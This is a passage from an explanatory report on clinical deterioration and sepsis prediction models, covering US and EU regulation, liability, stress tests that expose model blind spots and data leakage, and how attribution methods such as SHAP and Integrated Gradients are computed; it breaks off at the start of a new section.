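| What the software does | FDA's position | Criteria the FDA lists as failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules | 3 only |
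| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | 4 |
| Estimates risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules | 3 only |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Device | 4 |
| Detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis from patient information and raises an alarm | Device | 3 and 4 |
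| Identifies deterioration from hourly oximetry and heart rate and alerts staff | Device | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

The last row describes a deterioration alarm almost exactly, and the fourth row comes close. Avoiding continuous monitoring data wouldn't help a developer much, because an alarm based on ordinary medical information still fails the third and fourth criteria, as the sepsis example shows.

The model that produced the 3 a.m. alert for the woman recovering from bowel surgery may not meet the first two criteria. Nurses took each reading on their rounds, but the model compares her systolic pressure with the previous morning's, which makes the first criterion doubtful. The second is doubtful because the model uses the five-hour gap in the nursing notes as well as her vital signs, which are medical information. The FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support an input's relevance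 to patient care. The model falls short of the third criterion because it produces a single warning and not a list of options, but the FDA now overlooks this if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The alert fails the fourth criterion because its purpose is to get someone to the patient's bedside tonight. In the 2022 guidance, urgency came under the third criterion. In January 2026 the FDA moved it to the fourth and became more lenient about the third, so the new leniency does not extend to urgent alarms.

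If the vendor adds an explanation that shows the nurse whether the alert would have fired without the respiration rate of 26, she can judge the alert much better. The software is still a device, though, because the explanation doesn't make the decision less urgent or change the kind of data that the model analyses. Replacing the model with an interpretable one would not change the software's status either. Under a literal reading of the guidance, software that added up NEWS2 from hourly readings and paged the medical team would be a device, although a nurse can check the sum in seconds.

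The FDA's premise that urgency leaves clinicians no time to review a model's reasoning is more convincing for some alarms than for others. Nobody reviews a model's reasoning during a cardiac arrest. But a model that warns of deterioration within 24 hours may leave the nurse a few minutes to read three lines of explanation, and the agency's cardiovascular example still treats a 24-hour prediction as urgent. A rule based on how much time each nurse actually has would be fairer, but very hard to apply before the product is on sale.

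Because the alarm is a device, a company generally needs FDA clearance (which eCART has) or approval before selling it. Under the law, a regulator checks the product beforehand when the clinician has no time to check the reasoning. This is closer to Ghassemi's position than to that of people who want explanations.

Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring exempt software back under device rules. If the Secretary finds that a software function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, the department can propose an order, take public comments for at least 30 days and then make the order final. The Secretary must consider, among other things, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice.

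### What the FDA expects developers to disclose

For software that is not urgent, a developer can still meet the fourth criterion by telling users enough. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the purpose of the product, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how staff should obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
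- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data (so that a professional can see whether they resemble her own patients) and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

The agency expects this even when the algorithm is complex or proprietary. It also warns against overloading the reader and recommends putting the information that matters most for the decision first, with the rest available on request. Some developers may have to run usability tests to show that their design works.

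One of the FDA's examples shows how strictly it can read the list. The software suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. The decision is not urgent, the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling states its purpose, users and patients. The FDA still calls it a device, for three reasons. The developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs. The professional can't find out whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups. The professional also gets no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

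That last reason is the closest the FDA comes to asking for an attribution. But the agency doesn't prescribe a method or describe any test of whether the variables on the screen are the ones that drove the output. A developer could perhaps satisfy a reviewer with a plausible list of variables that did not reflect what drove the model's output.

The list is for software whose developer wants to avoid device regulation, so it doesn't apply to a deterioration alarm, but a hospital can still use it as a checklist when buying one. For the woman on the ward, the third item would show whether the training data included patients recovering from bowel surgery, and the fourth would show that her last lactate result was two days old or that nobody had ordered the test.

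### Predictive tools inside patient records

Many hospitals get their predictive models as part of the electronic patient record. If some of a product's functions are exempt from regulation, the FDA may regulate only the rest, so a deterioration alarm does not make the whole record system a medical device. But another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, certifies record systems and has its own disclosure rules.

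The US health IT office, ONC, published its requirements for predictive tools in January 2024 in a rule known as HTI-1, and they took effect for certified record systems at the start of 2025. If a vendor of such a system supplies a predictive tool, it must let users see 31 "source attributes". These include the tool's purpose and output, uses the developer cautions against, the inputs and training data, how the developer addressed fairness, how well the tool performed, whether it was tested on outside data, and its update schedule. The vendor must also publish a summary of how it manages the tool's risks.

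The source attributes describe the model as a whole. They would help a hospital warn nurses about when the model is likely to be wrong, as Ghassemi wants, but they don't explain why it raised an alert for a particular patient at a particular time. The duty covers tools that the record vendor supplies, but not models that the hospital bought elsewhere or that its data scientists built.

In December 2025 the office proposed removing the source attributes, which it calls "model cards", from certification as part of a wider deregulation programme called HTI-5. A hospital that wants this information would therefore do better to require it in its vendor contract than to rely on certification.

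### What the EU's AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring people for credit. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I and that an outside body must assess before sale. Medical devices come under Annex I, and the EU's device regulation usually requires an outside assessment of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial deterioration alarm will normally be high-risk.

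*Article 13* requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and the data it needs. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output. Because of the words "where applicable", a developer whose system offers no explanation of individual predictions doesn't obviously break the rule, but it must still show that hospital staff can interpret the output. Standards bodies and courts will have to settle whether a predicted risk of 0.81 with a good table of error rates would be enough.

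Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and decide to disregard it. The FDA assumes that a nurse has no time to review an urgent alarm, so it requires regulatory review of the software. The EU also requires outside assessment, but it expects the developer to make the nurse's review possible as well. This second requirement is harder to meet during a night shift, and a developer would need evidence from real users to show that it had met it.

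Neither article applies to deterioration alarms yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which include medical devices.

The Act will apply to an alarm already on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some alarms may never have to comply. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter for public hospitals. Vendors retrain deterioration models as patients and charting habits change, and it isn't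 clear when retraining counts as a significant design change. If ordinary retraining doesn't count, companies have a reason to launch before August 2028 and then avoid redesigning the product, even to add explanations.

The requirements may also be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it can limit the Act's duties because product law already gives equal protection. The duties it may limit include those in Articles 13 and 14. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would go further by moving medical devices to another part of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery there but not medical devices.

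*Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which include those for triaging patients in emergency care. A patient who collapsed in the waiting room after the software ranked them as low priority might therefore be able to use it. The woman on the ward probably could not, because her alarm is high-risk through Annex I.

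Even where Article 86 applies, it concerns the decision and the system's part in it. A hospital could perhaps comply without giving the score's inputs, by explaining that the score put the patient in the third priority group and that a nurse confirmed this after seeing her. Article 86 still takes effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that define an Annex III system as high-risk start 16 months later, so it is hard to see how a patient could use the right in the meantime.

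### Automated decisions under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with some exceptions. When such a decision does take place, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights overlap with Article 86 of the AI Act, which AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reads as applying only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

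In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what counts as meaningful information about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company considered its method a trade secret, it had to submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

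The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, which shows which changes in the inputs would change the prediction. For the woman on the ward, such an explanation might be that the model would not have raised an alert if her respiration rate at 19:40 had been 18. The judges also wanted an account of what was actually done with the data, so a plausible explanation that was not faithful to the model would presumably not be enough.

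The ruling applies only to automated decisions, however, and a nurse decides what to do about a ward alert. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in December 2023, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. A hospital that let a score alone determine who got the last intensive care bed would probably be making automated decisions, even if a person signed off on them. An alert that leads a nurse to take another set of readings is very different, because another set of readings hardly counts as a significant effect.

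### Liability for following or overriding an alert

None of these rules determines who pays if the woman comes to harm. In a negligence claim against a clinician, courts in the United States and England compare the clinician's conduct with the standard expected of a competent member of the profession. English courts usually ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion would have supported that conduct and, since the House of Lords decided *Bolitho* in 1997, whether that opinion withstands logical analysis. In the United States, the details vary by state.

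A clinician cannot defend a bad decision merely by showing that the software recommended it, and she is not negligent merely because she overrode an alert that turned out to be right. A nurse who examines the patient, repeats the readings and writes this down has a good defence whatever the model predicted. If she dismisses the alert without going to the bedside, her defence is poor, particularly as the system will probably have recorded when she dismissed it. A doctor who gives a litre of fluid because the screen listed low blood pressure, without looking for the cause, is also in a weak position.

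There is very little case law on predictive alarms, so many other legal questions are unsettled. A court might treat a hospital's rule that staff must respond to every alert as evidence of the standard of care, even though most alerts are false. It is unclear whether a court would expect a nurse to have read an explanation two clicks away, or how it would divide the blame between a nurse who overrode the alert, a hospital that set the threshold and a vendor whose model used the gap in her notes. As more hospitals install such alarms, patients' lawyers may also start to argue that a hospital without one was negligent.

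Vendors also face product liability claims. In the United States, FDA clearance doesn't generally protect a manufacturer from such claims under state law, as the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), although the stricter premarket approval process blocks most of them. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. An injured patient who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove.

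The directive may give vendors a stronger reason to explain predictions than the AI Act does, at least when an alert leads to a court case. A vendor can more easily rebut the presumption if it can show which readings produced a prediction and that the software handled them as designed. But this requires records that experts can examine months later, and those may be of little use to a nurse at the bedside. The EU has no special liability rules for the clinician or the hospital, because in 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. Claims against them still fall under national negligence law, which differs between member states.

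## Tests that expose errors inside deterioration models

A model can have a high AUROC and still fail one kind of patient almost completely, because the AUROC is an average over all the patients who deteriorated. Suppose 1,000 patients in a validation study deteriorated, and 20 of them had dangerously slow breathing but no other abnormal reading. If the model ignores slow breathing, it ranks those 20 more or less at random instead of near the top, and the AUROC falls by about 0.01 (2% of the patients times a loss of 0.5). A drop that small is easy to miss in a validation report, but most of the 20 patients would get no alert.

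Someone could find a fault like this by reading explanations of single predictions, examining the whole model, or running a stress test, which means deliberately changing patients' records or the hospital's working conditions and checking the effect on the predictions. Which methods work depends on the fault.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in a large US project in the mid-1990s compared methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

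Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the care that kept these patients alive. Validation on other past patients could not have caught the mistake, because hospitals had treated those patients the same way, so predicting a lower risk for asthma patients would have improved the model's score.

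The researchers chose logistic regression for use with real patients. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks too, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnant women were at low risk, because doctors treat them aggressively.

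Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that adds up one curve for each of 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case the readable model was no less accurate. Asthma still lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. Not having had a blood urea test also lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order one for patients who look well.

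Inspecting the whole model was the best way to find this fault, because a doctor who goes through the curves will see that asthma wrongly lowers the predicted risk, even if she had never thought about asthma. An explanation of a single prediction would show the fault only for a patient with asthma. That patient's score would be too low to raise an alert, so a system that explains only its alerts would never show it. A stress test that switches asthma on and off in a patient's record would also work, but somebody has to think of testing asthma, and likewise pregnancy and every other input.

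### How a model picks up a doctor's suspicion

With asthma, treatment hid a danger from the model. Treatment can also give the answer away. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and this is how a model can seem to predict it:

1. At 14:00 a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient and suspects sepsis.
2. At 14:05 she orders an antibiotic and a blood culture, which is a test for bacteria in the blood. Both orders go into the electronic record.
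3. At 14:20 the model recalculates the patient's risk. In its training data, an antibiotic order was much more common among patients with sepsis than among others, so the score jumps and raises an alert.
4. At 15:00 a blood result shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the formal definition of sepsis.
5. Months later, a researcher compares the times and credits the model with a correct prediction 40 minutes in advance.

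The alert told the doctor nothing. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression sold by Epic Systems, whose patient record software many US hospitals use. Antibiotics are among its inputs. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition. Kamran and colleagues scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions:

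| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is no better than guessing. (The University of Michigan's press release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the 0.62 as the share of the time that the model was correct, but it is an AUROC, which measures ranking.) Blood cultures leaked the most information. The AUROC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues discarded only the predictions made after a culture order, and 0.61 when they did the same for fluids.

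The orders don't explain the whole fall, however. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so perhaps more than half of Epic's drop came from having to predict earlier with less data. The scoring method may also have contributed, because it used the highest score from each stay. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition five hours after admission, whereas the others typically stayed for 86 hours and had many more chances to reach a high score. The study shows that Epic's model gave doctors at one hospital almost no useful warning before they acted, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the model's apparent skill came from their orders.

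In the Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson replied that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published findings of positive effects on patients. A later section covers whether warning systems improve outcomes.

Any doctor who read an explanation listing "antibiotic ordered at 14:05" would see the shortcut, and so would anyone allowed to see the weights of Epic's model. But neither the explanation nor the weights would show that the alerts usually come too late. Kamran and colleagues showed this using only the scores and the times of the orders, so a hospital can run the same test on a model whose vendor keeps its workings secret. The test also catches late alerts that have a clinically plausible explanation, such as fever, a fast pulse and a high white cell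 count in a patient who is already on antibiotics.

### Whether the newer sepsis model has the same fault

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which uses boosted trees and is retrained on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. That is a large improvement, but Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

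Part of this good result may come from how the researchers defined sepsis. A patient counted as having it only if doctors had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counted as not having it, and an alert for that patient counted as false. The model was also live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would then help the patient meet the definition and make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and point out that sepsis rates did not change after hospitals introduced the new version.

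Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second problem by running the model at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians the scores. Using the same general definition of sepsis as Wong and colleagues, they found an AUROC of 0.89, which didn't fall when they discarded predictions made after orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But that definition already dates sepsis from the culture or the antibiotic, so there were few such predictions to discard. Discarding predictions made after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC to 0.75, but raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with the share of alerts that are true, from 0.24 to 0.38. Losing information alone would not raise that measure, so the comparison probably also changed which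 patients were counted, which makes the 0.75 hard to interpret.

How researchers count predictions can matter as much as the orders do. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted each patient once, using the highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The share of alerts that were true fell from 14.5% to 4%. Nurses receive predictions one at a time, so the lower figures are closer to their experience.

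### When and how often staff measure

A model's inputs can still reflect the staff's suspicion after orders are removed, because suspicion also affects when staff take measurements. Hospitals usually draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds, and a test at another hour often means that staff were worried about the patient. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day when staff order a laboratory test predicts death, sometimes better than the result does.

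Removing the record-keeping inputs barely changed the AUROC in Boulanger's data, but the model was tested under the same conditions it was trained in, and record-keeping habits may differ at another hospital. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on the first 48 hours of 7,762 intensive care stays at one hospital and tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals. Adding trends in the vital signs and laboratory values to the latest readings raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870 at the original hospital and from 0.790 to 0.819 at the others. Also adding the timing and frequency of measurements raised it further at the original hospital, to 0.876, but not at the others (0.818).

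Pike then ran a stress test, deleting the last 12 hours of measurements from each record and comparing the result with deleting the same number at random. A computer failure or a badly understaffed night could leave a similar gap in measurements on a real ward. He scored the models by log loss, a penalty that is larger when a model gives a low probability to what happened. Deleting the last 12 hours increased the penalty more than random deletion did, by 0.032 for the model that used timing and frequency and by 0.007 for the model that used only trends.

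Measurement patterns are sometimes worth keeping, though. When Pike trained on the many hospitals instead, the patterns improved predictions both at hospitals the model had not seen and at the original one. That held even when he cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals probably mattered more than the number of patients. An explanation listing "four lactate tests since noon" would show that a model was using staff behaviour, but only a test at other hospitals, or with measurements deleted, would show whether that was safe.

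Researchers can also simulate a change in the hospital itself. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) describes a simulated emergency department during a mass casualty incident, with more arrivals, fewer clinicians and slower laboratory work. Under these conditions, models that predicted which patients would stay longer than four hours missed one to five more such patients per 100 visits. Length of stay is very different from deterioration, but a sudden rush of patients would disturb the timing of measurements on a ward in much the same way, and explanations read in quiet weeks would not reveal this.

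### Synthetic patients with dangerous vital signs

The most direct check is to give a model data for a patient who is plainly in danger and see whether the predicted risk goes up. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues applied this test to models that predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. They trained the models on two public datasets of American patients, MIMIC-III (21,139 stays) and eICU (30,681 stays). The models included a logistic regression, three tree models and a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Most of the detailed results concern the logistic regression and two versions of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads measurements in time order. The "channel-wise" version processes each measurement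 separately before combining them.

To make the test patients, Pias and colleagues started with five real survivors whose readings were steady and healthy. They chose one vital sign, such as respiration rate, and went through the range of values seen in the dataset in steps of one. For each value, they made a copy of the patient's record, replaced that vital sign with 48 hourly readings around the value, and left the rest unchanged. They did the same with pairs of vital signs, and with six at once: both blood pressures, glucose, respiration rate, heart rate and temperature. They also varied scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness by how a patient opens the eyes, speaks and moves.

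For 12 further cases they let an algorithm make the patient worse. It started from a healthy record and repeatedly nudged the readings in whichever direction most increased the LSTM's error, which for a healthy patient means pushing up the predicted risk. In all, they produced 177,507 test cases. Their headline result is that the models failed to recognise 66% of the dangerous conditions, but the figure varied greatly by model and by test. The table shows the share of dangerous cases that each model recognised:

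| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign in the critical range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs in the critical range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Vital signs that worsen over 48 hours | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The LSTM's lead in the last row is not surprising, since the algorithm built those cases by following that network's own predictions.

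Neither LSTM detected very slow breathing, low oxygen saturation, high temperature or abnormal glucose. For very fast breathing, the channel-wise network's predicted risk averaged 0.05, far below its alert threshold of 0.22. Its predicted risk for a body temperature under 34 °C was at most 0.08. The logistic regression responded to low oxygen, but it detected danger at only one end of each vital sign's range, because a single weight can move the risk in only one direction as a reading rises. When all six vital signs were critically high, it predicted a lower risk than for the original healthy patient.

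The channel-wise network gave erratic results on the coma scale. It assigned a risk of 0.01 to a patient who could open their eyes and speak normally but did not move at all, and 0.58 to an otherwise identical patient who had some movement. The logistic regression did better, giving every severe injury a risk of at least 0.3.

The transformer was more responsive than the LSTM, but it too missed very slow breathing and high temperature. The random forest reacted to most abnormal readings, though not to very fast breathing. Two kinds of boosted trees hardly reacted, despite doing well on the ordinary test set. eCARTv5 also uses boosted trees, but Churpek's group trained it on far more patients and for a different outcome, so it may not share this weakness. We can't tell from its AUROC alone.

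Pias and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, in which most readings lie near the middle of the range and few patients have extreme ones. They tried adding synthetic deaths to the training data and giving real deaths more weight, and neither helped much.

The study has serious limits as evidence about hospital products. The researchers trained all the models themselves on public data and tested no commercial system. The models predicted death at any point in the hospital stay, whereas a ward alarm predicts deterioration within hours. The test patients were unrealistic, because someone who breathes at a dangerous rate for two days will rarely have otherwise normal readings. By the researchers' measure, the cases with several abnormal vital signs differed from the training data nearly three times as much as the ordinary test set did. They accept that some failure was to be expected,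 but argue that it is still unacceptable because real patients could have such readings.

The labels are a bigger problem. Two doctors reviewed 18 cases. For the other 177,489, the researchers relied on published normal ranges and assumed that a patient with critical readings should count as a death. But about 87% of the real patients in MIMIC-III survived, many of them because staff treated their abnormal readings. A model that gives a feverish patient a 10% risk of death may be right about what happens in an intensive care unit, where doctors treat fevers, but it would still be a bad alarm, for the same reason as the model that rated asthma as safe. So the 66% is best read as the share of dangerous readings for which the models' risk estimates were too low to raise an alert. It doesn't show that 66% of the predictions would have been wrong.

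Explanations of alerts would not have revealed these blind spots, because the affected patients would not have triggered an alert. A ranking of the most important inputs would have been misleading, because glucose and temperature ranked high for the LSTM, yet it barely reacted to abnormal glucose or a dangerously high temperature. It took the stress test to find the neural networks' errors, but reading the weights would have been enough for the logistic regression. Thirteen of its 17 measurements had negative weights, and any doctor would question a model in which a rising temperature always lowers the risk.

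Pias and colleagues suggest that hospitals could apply simple medical rules first, so that patients in obvious danger never depend on the model, though they warn that writing such rules for measurements over time is laborious. On an ordinary ward, NEWS2 already provides some of these rules. It gives 3 points, enough to prompt a review, to anyone breathing eight times a minute or less, regardless of their other vital signs. A hospital that installs a learned model could keep NEWS2 running beside it, but staff would still get NEWS2's false alerts.

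## How explanations of time-series predictions are computed

Explanation methods differ most in how they treat two vital signs that are more dangerous together than apart. For example, a hypothetical patient is breathing fast and has low blood pressure, and a model uses only those two inputs. The reference input is a typical ward patient with normal values for both.

| Breathing rate | Blood pressure | Predicted risk |
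|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.05 |
| Fast | Normal | 0.15 |
| Normal | Low | 0.20 |
| Fast | Low | 0.50 |

Fast breathing alone adds 0.10 to the risk and low blood pressure alone adds 0.15, but together they add 0.45. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the patient has both signs, and the model doesn't determine how to divide it between them. Each explanation method has its own rule for dividing it, so two methods can give different answers about the same patient without either being wrong.

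### Dividing the risk into shares

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. The same method can divide a rise in predicted risk among a model's inputs. The calculation starts from the reference input, replaces its values with the patient's one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the risk. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each input's changes.

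If breathing goes in first, it adds 0.10 and blood pressure then adds 0.35. If blood pressure goes in first, it adds 0.15 and breathing then adds 0.30. The averages are 0.20 for breathing and 0.25 for blood pressure, which sum to the 0.45 rise. Each sign has received half of the disputed 0.20. The general formula is:

share of input i = sum over all sets S of other inputs of ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( f(S and i) − f(S) )

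M is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and f(S) is the predicted risk when only the inputs in S have the patient's real values. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, this proportion is always a half.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP for Shapley values of a model's inputs. They proved that only these values divide a prediction into additive shares that meet three conditions. The shares must sum to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction. An absent input must get no share. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much in every combination of inputs, its share must not fall. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't specify which reference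 to use or what it means for a blood pressure to be absent, and the shares depend heavily on both.

For a simple score such as NEWS2, Shapley values repeat what the nurse can already see. Lundberg and Lee write that the "best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". They show that when a model only adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. NEWS2 also adds up points, so the Shapley share of the pulse is the patient's points for pulse minus the average patient's.

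Shapley values are hard to compute exactly for a complex model because there are so many combinations of inputs. Ninety-seven inputs have 2⁹⁷ subsets, or about 10²⁹. Lundberg later published TreeSHAP, an exact shortcut for boosted trees that makes the values quick to compute for a model like eCARTv5. For other models, the software tries a random sample of input orders, or fits a regression to the predictions for a random sample of combinations. LIME, an older method from 2016, also fits a regression around the patient's values, but it weights the combinations by rule of thumb, so its shares may not sum to the prediction.

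Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, estimated how long it would take to explain the predictions of neural networks trained on hospital records. Explaining 137,778 predictions of death would take 300 hours with the regression version of SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and they recommend against both. That is about eight seconds per prediction with SHAP and two with LIME, so computing time matters much more to a safety team that wants to explain a whole year of predictions than to a nurse who opens one alert.

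### Removing one input, or following the slope

Occlusion is the simplest method. It replaces one input, runs the model again, and takes the fall in risk as that input's importance:

importance of input i = f(patient) − f(patient with input i replaced)

Replacing the fast breathing with a normal rate lowers the risk from 0.50 to 0.20, so its importance is 0.30. The importance of blood pressure is 0.35. These sum to 0.65, although the risk rose by only 0.45, because occlusion credits each sign with the whole 0.20 that arises only when both are present. Occlusion can also give too little credit. Suppose another model put the risk at 0.50 when either or both signs were present and at 0.05 otherwise. Replacing one sign would not change the risk while the other remained, so occlusion would rate both as unimportant. Their Shapley values would be 0.225 each. *ISeeU* (2019), which describes a model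 that predicts death in intensive care, prefers Shapley values for this reason.

Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks, and it uses the slope of the risk, meaning how fast the prediction changes as one input changes slightly. The slope at the patient's own values can mislead. If a model's risk climbs until the breathing rate reaches 30 and then levels off, the slope at 35 is zero, and a method that looks only there would report that breathing doesn't matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the slope along a straight line from the reference input r to the patient's values x:

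share of input i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations of the network. The shares always sum to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the patient's risk and the reference risk.

In the example, let a (breathing) and b (blood pressure) run from 0 (normal) to 1 (as abnormal as this patient's), and let the risk be 0.05 + 0.10a + 0.15b + 0.20ab, which matches the table at all four corners. The slope for breathing is 0.10 + 0.20b, which averages 0.20 because b rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the line. The average slope for blood pressure is 0.25. These averages equal the Shapley shares, but the two methods can disagree sharply. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference is zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley gives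 half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets certain reasonable conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims, and they give four sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients meets. This repairs the mathematics, but these conditions may not be the ones that matter on a ward.

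The method doesn't work for boosted trees because their predictions change in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. For neural networks, a related method called DeepLIFT needs less computation because it passes differences from the reference back through the network only once. However, it can give different explanations for two networks that make identical predictions.

### Why the risk is high and why it is rising

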